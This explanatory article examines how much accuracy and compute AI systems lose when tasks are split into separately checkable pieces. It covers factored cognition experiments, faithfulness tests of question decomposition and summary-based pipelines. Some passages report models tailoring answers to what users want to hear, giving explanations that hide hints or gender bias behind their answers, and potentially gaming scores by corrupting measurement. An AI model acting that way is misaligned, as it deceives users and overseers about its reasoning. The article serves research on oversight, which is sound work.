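# The performance cost of splitting AI tasks into separately checkable pieces

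## Why split AI work into checkable pieces, and how the cost is measured

In AI, decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks and combining their results into one answer. Engineers who build on language models do this because a long task may exceed what a model can read at once, and because subtasks that run in parallel finish sooner. AI safety researchers are interested in it because a person or a second model can inspect a small piece of work more easily than a large one, which should make the system easier to check. But dividing the work can also make the result worse, slower or more expensive, because a subtask that looks easy to separate may depend on a fact elsewhere in the task. The size of the loss varies greatly with the method of division and the kind of task.

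### One question about a paper, answered two ways

A simple case came up while Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was building Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific literature. Users often want to know whether a medical trial gave its control group a placebo, and what the placebo was. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) had the same language model answer this in two ways.

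The first method used a single prompt to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which could handle 4,096 tokens (often words or fragments of words), including both prompt and reply. The researchers filled the prompt with as much of the trial report as would fit, asked whether the study was placebo-controlled, and told the model to think step by step. They then asked for a verdict of yes, no or unclear, and a one-sentence description of the placebo.

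In the second method, the same model answered many small questions. One branch of the program examined the trial's arms, the groups into which participants were divided. In separate calls, the model compared paragraphs two at a time to find the most relevant ones, named the arms from those paragraphs, described each arm, and judged whether any arm looked like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. In the other branch, the model judged, for each paragraph of the report, whether it showed that the trial used a placebo. Fixed rules then combined the answers. For the paragraphs, the result was "no" if any answer was "no", and otherwise "yes" if any answer was "yes".

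The single prompt returns some reasoning and a verdict but doesn't show which part of the report the verdict rests on, so anyone who doubts it has to go back and read the report. When the split version processed a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, one call received a single short paragraph about a placebo bottled and labelled identically to the drug, and the model answered "yes". A checker can open that call and confirm the answer in a few seconds.

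Errors are just as visible. In the same run, the call that checked whether participants could tell which arm they were in returned "yes", although the placebo had been described two steps earlier as coming in an identical bottle. That wrong answer made the whole branch return "unclear". Reppert and colleagues read the records of many runs and found that this happened whenever the branch suspected a placebo, and that nearly all of the program's accuracy came from the paragraph-by-paragraph branch.

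When a model answers a single prompt, a checker can read its written reasoning, but nobody can verify that this reasoning led to the answer. If the task is split so that a second call receives only the first call's output, and nothing else from which it could solve the task, then that output must lie on the causal path to the final answer. The inside of each call is as opaque as before, but each call does a smaller part of the task.

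On held-out trials, the split version got the yes-or-no question right 98% of the time, against 69% for the single prompt, and the description right 65% of the time, against 30%. These scores don't show that splitting has no performance cost, or that it improves performance, because the model's small capacity meant that the single prompt could leave out much of a long report, and the split version made many calls while the single prompt made very few. A crude keyword search that the researchers wrote by hand got 94% on the yes-or-no question. Current models can easily take in whole papers, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the two versions still differ in what a checker can inspect.

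### Supervising steps and supervising results

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the reasoning behind this program by contrasting two ways of deciding whether to trust a system. Under outcome supervision, developers optimise the system for how well its final results score. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three neural networks looks like a model of the world, but training optimised all three together for winning, so none of them need hold anything a person could interpret. Under process supervision, people judge whether each step is the right thing to do. For example, engineers had no record of earlier launches to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

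Ought gives two arguments for supervising an AI system's process rather than its outcomes. First, some of the most important tasks have no usable outcomes to learn from. For example, the effects of a policy over thirty years take too long to observe to be useful as training data. Second, where a score exists, it may be easier for a sufficiently capable system to raise the score by corrupting the measurement than by doing the task.

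Both arguments depend on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. Ought calls this factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem through many small subtasks that are readable and self-contained, so that someone can solve each one without knowing the larger task. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but its answer reaches you at once. Each copy can then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. It is an open empirical question whether some problems stay out of reach however large this tree grows, and Ought went on to run experiments on it with human workers.

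The case for process has weak points even if the hypothesis holds. A program of thousands of readable steps is still a large program, and an engineer may find it easier to predict the failures of a network trained for one known goal than those of an equally capable but complicated system of modules. Supervising steps also doesn't always require splitting the work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model rewarded for each correct reasoning step on mathematics problems did significantly better than one rewarded only for correct final answers, even when both were judged by their final answers. But those steps formed a single chain of reasoning, so this kind of supervision doesn't guarantee what caused the answer, as isolated calls do.

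### Why the cost decides whether anyone uses such systems

Ought expected developers to face pressure to abandon systems built from checkable parts. A developer can take any system built from meaningful parts and train them all together to raise a single overall metric. The score rises, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and ended with networks trained end to end, and Reppert and colleagues predicted that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance. Ought argued that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will want checkable systems for high-stakes uses, but will switch only if those systems are good enough to be a realistic option.

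How large a performance penalty is acceptable depends on how the AI system is used. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Leike is much less concerned about penalties for AI systems that do safety research, which do not compete for customers. If the safety work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% penalty would raise that to only 11%. A design that would fail as a commercial product could therefore still be worth using for safety research.

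### The parts of a split system

A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, including instructions, documents and its own earlier work. The context window is the upper limit on that text, and Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory. As the context gets longer, models recall its contents less accurately, an effect known as context rot. Splitting a task can therefore sometimes raise accuracy, because each piece gets a shorter and cleaner context.

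Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. For example, it might run a search, read the results, and decide what to search for next. A subagent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent and starts with a fresh context. The agent that assigns the subtasks and combines the results is the orchestrator, or lead agent. Anthropic says a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

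A pipeline is a fixed sequence of model calls, with no orchestrator making decisions as it runs. Each stage receives only what the previous stage passes on. The programmer Simon Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes two Anthropic engineers, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, who distinguish systems in which several model calls follow predefined patterns from systems in which the models direct their own process. A pipeline is the first kind. Elicit's original method for the placebo question was a two-stage pipeline in which a small ranking model chose the most relevant paragraph and a larger model wrote an answer from it. It got 14 trials wrong on the yes-or-no question, all of which did use a placebo. In every case, the first stage had failed to pick the paragraph that stated this clearly, so the second stage never received it and could not correct the error.

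Experimenters compare any split design with a single-agent baseline, the result of one model doing the whole task in one context. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the baseline this way in *When to Use Subagents*, and run it on the same software as the split versions so that differences in tooling do not affect the comparison.

### Two measures of the cost

Leike's essay describes the two common measures of cost. The first is accuracy lost, or how far the safer system scores below the baseline's score, Z, on some capability. The second is the percentage of extra computation the safer system needs to reach Z. For example, producing two answers every time and keeping the better one has a cost of 100%. (Leike puts the cost of producing four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but counting only the three extra answers gives 30%.) AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly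 separates performance from cost, and adds a third kind of competitiveness, whether a system can be ready as early as its rivals.

For splitting, the first measure makes sense only at a matched budget, meaning the whole and split versions may use the same amount of computation. Otherwise, extra tokens can make up for a split design's losses, so it appears to lose nothing. Which design is better can also depend on which of the two measures is used. In this invented example, one agent that does the whole task reaches 90% accuracy with 100,000 tokens, and two split designs are candidates to replace it.

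| Invented design | Accuracy at 100,000 tokens | Tokens needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole task | 90% | 100,000 |
| A: many tiny steps, each with its own check | 84% | 150,000 |
| B: three large subtasks that pass on summaries | 87% | 400,000 |

B does better on accuracy lost at a matched budget, losing 3 points against A's 6. A does much better on extra computation at equal accuracy, needing 50% more tokens against B's 300%. This would happen if A used so many tokens repeating instructions for every step that it ran short at 100,000 but made good use of any more it got. B would waste few tokens, but its summaries would occasionally drop a fact that a later subtask needs, and extra tokens would help only by allowing the whole task to be rerun, with no guarantee of a better result. A company with a fixed sum to spend on each question would choose B, and a user who needs 90%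 accuracy would choose A. If B's accuracy levelled off at 89%, the second measure would be undefined for B, because no amount of extra computation would get it to 90%.

Published results rarely include either measure directly. Yuan and colleagues report the score and the token count side by side, as does *Do More Agents Help* (2026), which compares six multi-agent designs with one single-agent controller. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of realistic command-line tasks, the single agent in Yuan and colleagues' experiments solved 76.7% with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 475 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. TDAG, a method that breaks up a task and generates a subagent for each part, solved 71.5% with 542 million and 13 million. Because TDAG scored lower while using more tokens, the gap of 5.2 points probably understates what it would lose at a matched token budget. It is unknown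 whether TDAG could catch up with more tokens, or how many it would need.

The measured cost also depends on which tokens the budget counts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matches systems only on "thinking tokens", which a model spends on intermediate reasoning, and leaves out prompts and final answers. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the architecture, but a chain of five calls has to read five prompts, so someone paying for all the tokens would see a larger cost than this comparison shows.

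### Splitting for speed is not splitting for checking

Most of the systems in these comparisons split work for reasons other than making it easier to check. Yuan and colleagues split it to use context efficiently. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, Anthropic's research agent uses a lead agent and several subagents so that complex searches run faster and find more. In company figures quoted by Willison, the team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about 4 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, and without a matched budget the figures cannot separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more tokens.

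Splitting a task this way can even leave a checker with less to look at. *LCM* (2026) describes a system for managing long contexts in which subagents keep all their intermediate tool calls private and return only a final answer to the parent agent. This is meant to keep clutter out of the parent's context, but it also hides the steps that a checker would want to see. A log might still preserve them for a human reader, but the parent, the obvious candidate to catch a subagent's mistake, sees only the conclusion.

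Results from such systems are still good evidence of how much performance is lost by splitting a task, since a subtask cut off from the rest of its task loses the same information whatever the reason for the split. They are not evidence of the benefit. Measuring that would require planting errors in the work and comparing how many a checker catches when given the pieces and when given the whole. Even Ought's placebo study did not do this. The program's own developers inspected the steps, and they wanted to improve the program and had the correct answers, whereas the safety argument is about a checker who does not know the answer.

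## Factored cognition experiments: solving a problem without seeing all of it

Ought tried factored cognition with people in 2018, and researchers have since tried it with language models, which can answer the same questions both whole and split into pieces. Ought's participants spent much of their time working out what others had already done. Splitting the questions lowered the models' accuracy by a few points, mostly when a model working on one piece could no longer see the original question.

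### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought called Relay, in which programmers took turns working on the same puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both some insight and a working program. An easy one asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in an editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over both. The chain ended when someone's program produced the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

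One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. In the relay, 103 volunteer programmers began 40 problems, worked a total of 48 hours and solved four. Ought's interim count was 281 turns, or about seven turns and 70 minutes per problem. That is within the range for a single player, so many chains may have failed only because they stopped too early. Only 25 chains included more than five people.

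The longest chain, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players and nearly seven hours, about a seventh of all the work in the experiment. The players made a lot of progress, but one line of code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the code reached the last player. Each player after the mistake had ten minutes to understand a large program and find the line. One participant later pointed out that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, so it's hard to hand that task to someone who understands neither.

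Some handovers did work. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built on each other's work and quickly got the answer. On a problem about prime numbers, one task in the notes was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a participant new to the problem could do in ten minutes without understanding anything else. The same participant also opened documents ten pages long with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading them took the whole turn.

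Players responded by inventing conventions, such as marking notes with square brackets and strikethrough so that the next person could tell what to skip. On one problem they spent several turns tidying the document. Ought found three habits helpful: restating the problem more simply for the next player, writing tests for parts of the solution, and keeping a task list that showed which tasks were ready to start. All of this takes time away from the problem itself. If a player spent three minutes reading and three writing notes, for example, a ten-minute turn would leave four minutes for progress, and an hour's worth of progress would take 15 turns, or two and a half hours.

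The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not timed anyone solving the same problems alone. Skill also varied so much that some volunteers could not have solved these puzzles however the work was arranged, so it is hard to attribute a failure to the division of work. Most people took only a few turns, so they had little practice at leaving the problem in a better state for the next person, and they could not be sure that a stranger's code was correct. The count of four solutions also leaves out some near misses. On one problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, the best answer after 13 attempts was off by one part in a hundred million.

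Relay also gave each player access to the original problem and all the notes, but not enough time to read them. It therefore tests how well players can continue each other's work, under a weaker restriction than factored cognition proposes.

### A reading question divided into a tree

A second series of experiments used Ought's web application Mosaic, which showed each participant one subquestion at a time and hid the rest of the question tree. Participants could answer the subquestion or write further subquestions. In late 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In six of them they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds for each subquestion.

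The organisers estimated that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. That is roughly a twelvefold slowdown, or about 1,100% extra time on the second of the two measures in the previous section. Participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted because the sessions lasted only an hour. Ought expected that they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

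Part of the slowdown came from the rules. The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work but also made them frantic, and the organisers came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each subquestion. They also introduced "oracles", participants with full information and unlimited time who answered the subquestions that clearly could be divided, so that the others could work on those where success was in doubt.

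### Three stages of factored decomposition

Language models remove some of these difficulties. They read a page in seconds, and copies of one model all have the same skill. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one model the same questions in several ways, which provided the baseline that the human experiments lacked. The model came from the same base as Claude 1.3, so the scores are historical. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections.

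Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages. One of their examples asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's all-time scoring record:

1. In the decomposition stage, the model sees the whole question and lists subquestions, some with blanks for earlier answers: who holds the record, who is the wife of that player, and what is her maiden name.
2. In the subquestion-answering stage, a call with a fresh context receives only the first subquestion and answers "LeBron James". The decomposing model gets this answer, fills in the blank, and sends out "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" as the next subquestion. It can also drop or reword subquestions as it goes. The two stages alternate until the decomposing model signals that it has enough.
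3. In the recomposition stage, another call receives the original question, the answer choices and the list of subquestions with their answers, and picks a choice.

Only the second stage works without the original question. To measure the effect of this isolation, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with two that use a single context. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers subquestions in one context, so it can see the original question and its earlier answers throughout. The researchers also had the model answer directly after seeing some worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

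| Question set | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts to combine) | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA (implicit steps) | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

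Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and answering those subquestions in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8. Together, these changes raised the share of wrong answers from 14.0% to 18.2%, an increase of almost a third. On the science questions, answering in separate contexts was less accurate than using no written reasoning. Splitting may suit those questions badly because many of them depend on one fact and the wording of the choices.

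This comparison does not control for token use. Factored decomposition makes a separate call for each subquestion and another each time the decomposing model updates its list, so it probably used more tokens than chain of thought, and it still scored lower.

### Subquestions that make no sense alone

One cause of the loss, visible in the records, is that a subquestion can depend on information missing from the context that receives it. In one case, the model had to answer whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. Its first subquestion was which pests and parasites affect eggplants, and the answer included insects, fungi, roundworms and rodents. It then sent this subquestion to a fresh context: "Do spiders eat those kinds of pests or parasites?" The call that received it had no way to know which kinds. The model still reached the right answer in this case, but Radhakrishnan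 and colleagues saw it fail in this way repeatedly, sometimes requesting the same missing information again and failing again.

The prompt was meant to prevent subquestions that make no sense without the original problem. It tells the model that someone else will answer each subquestion without seeing that problem, and instructs it never to write "the teacher" or "the father" without further explanation and to quote whole passages where necessary. Following these instructions puts enough context in each subquestion for it to make sense alone, but it also makes the subquestion longer, so whoever checks it has more to read.

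Reppert and colleagues met the same problem when they divided scientific papers into paragraphs. A paragraph might name the groups in a trial without identifying the trial or describing its method, so a model that saw only that paragraph could not describe the groups properly. Their workflow, iterated decomposition, finds and repairs such failures. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on papers with known answers, reads the records of failed runs, and changes the step that caused the error. They applied it to the placebo questions described earlier, to three questions about who took part in a trial, and to questions about papers on language processing.

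| Task | First program | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in the paper | 40% | 70% |
| Name the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Report how far participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions on language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The table measures how much a developer can recover by repairing a bad division, here 17 to 40 points. It doesn't compare a whole task with a divided one, because the first program was Elicit's two-stage pipeline.

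On the question about adherence to treatment, four fifths of the errors were reports that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. In all 51 of these cases, the first stage had passed on the wrong paragraph. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. The final program came close to 77% by passing on several paragraphs and adding examples of questions that an expert had answered.

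The examples made a large difference because the isolated call had no information about what kind of answer the larger task needed. Without them, its answer about one trial in nursing homes was that compliance was good. With them, the answer also included that participants took in about 400 kilocalories a day, which a reviewer of the trial would want to know.

More context was not always better, though. In another attempt, a model rewrote each paragraph to include relevant details from earlier ones. Compared with the same program without this step, accuracy rose from 55% to 65% for naming experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% for naming groups and from 61% to 54% for describing adherence to the treatment. Most paragraphs about adherence already made sense alone, and the additions only cluttered them. A developer who wants isolated pieces to work has to decide what context each one needs.

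### The same comparison on newer models

Better models might have made this loss disappear. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six collections, which the models had to answer from memory. The strongest were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are far more capable than the 2023 model, though stronger models have come out since.

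The experiment also removes bad plans as a source of error. A model translated each question into a fixed series of subquestions, and people checked every series. The models then answered in three ways: directly, with all the subquestions in one call, or with one call per subquestion and without seeing the original question. The next table gives averages over the six collections, with changes in percentage points.

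| Model | Direct answer | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The weaker models gained because the checked plan did reasoning that they could not do reliably themselves. The two strongest models gained almost nothing from the plan, and lost between three and four points when each step ran in a separate call. Using separate calls instead of one lowered scores by 4.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost the same as the 3.8 points in the 2023 experiment. The agreement may be partly luck, as the questions and methods differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit the pattern, because it had already lost its three points when it followed the plan in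 one call.

The effect also varies widely around these averages. On MuSiQue, a collection of questions that chain several facts together, separate calls lowered GPT-5.1's score from 53.9% to 46.1%. On Bamboogle, whose questions have shorter chains, separate calls raised its score from 84.6% to 87.0%.

A plan can lose information even after people have checked it. An example from Madhwal and colleagues is the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its subquestions cover the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those cities. The answer to the last subquestion is a city, and a model that sees only that subquestion can't know that the original question was about a country. A system in practical use has to write its own plans, so its performance loss would probably be larger than the one in this table.

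Madhwal and colleagues propose another use for the split version. They have the model answer both directly and through the subquestions, and if the two answers conflict, the system replies "I don't know". In some tests, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct answer was right, the split answer agreed with it more than 50 times as often as it disagreed. Disagreement predicted errors better than the standard methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. The system keeps the direct answer's accuracy on the questions it answers, but it has to run both versions and sometimes withholds a correct answer.

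### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Isolated calls reduce accuracy, but they are meant to tie the answer to the written reasoning. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by interfering with the reasoning. In the first test, they cut it off after each step and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives its final answer after reading very little of the reasoning, the rest probably didn't matter. Their score is roughly the share of early answers that differ from the final one, averaged over all the cutoff points. It was 10.8 for chain of thought, 11.7 for subquestions in one context and 20.5 for subquestions in separate contexts.

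In the second test, they inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often its final answer changed. The answer changed for 9.6% of questions with chain of thought, 28.7% with subquestions in one context and 33.6% with separate contexts. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from the question-and-answer format, which barely reduces accuracy. Another part may come from the recomposition prompt, where the model is told that the subquestion answers are correct and that it should defer to them entirely.

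Even the best of these figures is low. The researchers judged that more than two thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that holds for factored decomposition too, the model ignored such errors at least half the time. Answering subquestions in isolation makes each subanswer more likely to affect the final answer, but the last call includes the whole question, so the model can still ignore a subanswer and answer from its own knowledge.

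#### A wrong hint in the prompt

The methods rank differently in a further test. The researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are curious what the model thinks. In the samples the researchers read, the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so a reader of the reasoning would not see what caused any loss of accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy without hint | Points lost with wrong hint | Accuracy that remains |
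|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 | 64.7% |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 56.5% |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 | 72.6% |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts ranked last on clean prompts but ranks first when the prompt includes a user's suggestion. The calls that answer the subquestions don't include the suggestion, so it can affect the final answer only through the choice of subquestions and the last call. Answering the subquestions in one context, which lost almost no performance on clean prompts, now ranks last.

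Whether separate contexts raise average accuracy depends on how often users make wrong suggestions. Let *p* be the share of prompts that contain one, and suppose that the others contain no suggestion. Chain of thought then scores 86.0 − 21.3*p*, and separate contexts score 81.8 − 9.2*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 4.2 / 12.1, or about 0.35, and separate contexts score higher only when *p* is above that threshold. Correct suggestions would push the threshold up, because chain of thought would benefit from them more. For a safety case, average accuracy may matter less than accuracy on the prompts with wrong suggestions, which separate contexts improve at any value of *p*.

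The same researchers found a case where answering subquestions in separate contexts looked better than it was. They gave the model questions on philosophy, politics and language research from users who had first stated their views, and counted how often it disagreed with the user. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree about half the time. The rate was 14.7% with separate contexts and 4.7% with chain of thought. But the records showed the model openly trying to work out what the user would want to hear. It failed more often with separate contexts, probably because its subquestions left out the description of the user. Separate contexts had blocked information the model was trying to use, and they would also block information it ought to use.

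#### Influences that pass through the cut

Newer small models still often give explanations that omit what influenced their answers. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) added hints to factual questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. After a correction for chance, the explanations mentioned the hint in about 22% of these cases for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B.

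Luo and colleagues argue that factored decomposition doesn't fully remove hidden influences, because a subquestion can still contain them. They cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in most of 100 trials, and still did so when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason. If a system divided this task by candidate, each subquestion would still describe "a 54-year-old man" or "a 26-year-old woman", so the bias could affect each isolated call.

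Luo and colleagues' own method cuts the input instead of the reasoning. The model answers the question and explains its answer. A second model lists the facts in the question and deletes those the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new context. The correlation between each fact's influence on the answer and how often explanations mentioned it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The method depends on how well the second model judges what the explanation credits, and it assumes that the answer doesn't need any fact the explanation left out.

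### Are companies evidence against it?

Many proposals for safe AI systems build on a tree of helpers like the one in the thought experiment of the previous section, with a person, or an AI that imitates a person, at every node. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such a tree would perform about as well as a bureaucracy. People divide cognitive problems badly, Wentworth wrote, and anyone who has done such work at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen it. (Wentworth called the piece a rant, intentionally one-sided and less kind than a considered view would be.)

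The evidence comes from everyday work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knows the law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Similarly, a product designer who can write code would usually do better than a designer working with an engineer. People have long had these problems and could make a lot of money by solving them, but there is still no general solution.

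Wentworth saw the relay as a predictable failure of the same sort. One participant had told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that in the end one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle in a single turn. But in Prize Strings, according to the organisers, three players built on each other's work.

Wentworth accepts that some work, such as production-line work, divides well, and that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person does. The dispute is about whether this still holds when none of them does a large share of the thinking. In a tree, each subproblem gets divided again, so a single subproblem that nobody can divide may spoil the result.

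Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on AI safety, replied that companies differ from such a tree in two ways. Their employees have different interests, and they are expensive, so a company can't simply add more coordinators. Economists rely on the first difference to explain why firms exist and why markets are inefficient. If everyone had the same goal, most of the inefficiency in their models would vanish, and it would be puzzling that people work in large hierarchies. Copies of one helpful assistant would share a goal and cost little. Dai was sceptical of the tree for other reasons, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence that evidence from companies carries over.

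Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is about information. People can learn from prices, for example, what something costs others, which is useful even when everyone wants the same thing. A commenter supported this with the story of a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk, until they agreed that each person would estimate the risk they took and pay the house a fixed price for it. Wentworth had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though almost everyone was working toward the same goals.

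Another commenter gave an engineering example of the information problem. Ten people designing a device have to keep explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a fault in the laser may be a change to the software. If a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it, the project would fail, because nobody would understand enough of it to notice such a fix.

One researcher argued that AI systems have an advantage over companies, because a developer has to work out a good procedure for dividing work only once and every copy of the model can then follow it, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depends on such procedures, researchers should test them on people now. The first researcher had predicted before the relay began that it would slow work on one hard puzzle more than fiftyfold, but was still hopeful about trees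 of AI models.

The experiments give Wentworth some support. The relay's volunteers lost track of a bug for much of a 41-person chain, though they had no careers or budgets to protect. Copies of GPT-5.1 answering trivia questions had no competing interests either, but they did worse when each saw only its own step. So at least part of the performance loss comes from missing information, even when everyone shares the same goal.

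The size of the loss is more favourable to Dai. Models that followed a fixed procedure lost about four points, while people needed perhaps twelve times as long, which suggests a good deal of the human overhead came from slow reading and lack of practice. Nobody in these experiments trained a model to divide questions well, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether this would shrink the loss.

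All of these tasks were also small enough for one person or one model to do alone, which made a baseline possible. The trees that Dai and Wentworth disagree about are for problems that no single helper could solve. In a set of separate questions, a piece that nobody can divide causes only one wrong answer. In a long project, all the later steps may depend on such a piece, and we can't learn how often that would happen from an average over 1,200 questions.

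## Pipelines that pass only summaries or transcripts forward

Unlike a model answering an isolated subquestion, a later stage in a pipeline is usually given the larger task, but it gets the source material only as an earlier stage wrote it, such as a summary of a report or a transcript of a recording. It can't recover anything the earlier stage left out, just as Elicit's later stages couldn't recover paragraphs that its ranking model failed to pick. The earlier stage also has to leave material out before anyone knows what the later stages will need.

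### Choosing what to keep before the question arrives

Long-running agents have this problem with their own notes. When an agent's history nears the limit of its context window, the software around it usually has the model write a summary, discards the history and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

*KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for such agents, argues that no summary is completely safe. There are more possible histories than short summaries, so at least two different histories must produce the same summary. If a later question has a different answer for each, a model that reads only the summary will be wrong about at least one of them.

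Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) proved in *Context Compaction Theory* that the shortest summary that can answer a set of questions at a given error rate is as long as the shortest message in the well-studied problem of one-way communication. In that problem, one party holds the data, another holds the question, and only the first can send a message. Known lower bounds on the message's length therefore apply to every summary, however good the model that writes it. For example, suppose an agent notes which outside packages a program uses and then compacts its history. Later, a user supplies a list of packages with known security holes and asks whether the program uses any of them. A summary that gives the right answer for every possible list needs about as much space as the agent's full notes on the packages.

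They also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. The model's context held 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and the instructions warned that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries described the list's general character (fake PayPal pages, malware, a good deal about Montreal and hockey) but kept almost none of the addresses. With only the summaries, the model got 51% to 56% of the questions wrong across three runs, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when the full list was still in its context. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing membership, would have got about a third wrong in the same space, so the summaries' short length explains only part of the failure.

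An arbitrary list is hard to summarise because no entry predicts another. Summaries work much better when the material is ordinary prose and the summariser already has the question. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a long document and a question, then passed its summary to a larger model, which answered. On questions about patients' medical records, answers based on summaries from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) were 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers when it read everything itself. On company financial reports, accuracy with these summarisers was 97% of GPT-4o's.

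Most of the loss in accuracy came from the first stage, the summariser. Enlarging it from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy on the medical records by about 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. Of the faulty summaries that He and colleagues classified, 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer and 30% lacked some necessary detail. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the stage that reads the source.

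### A book summarised in pieces

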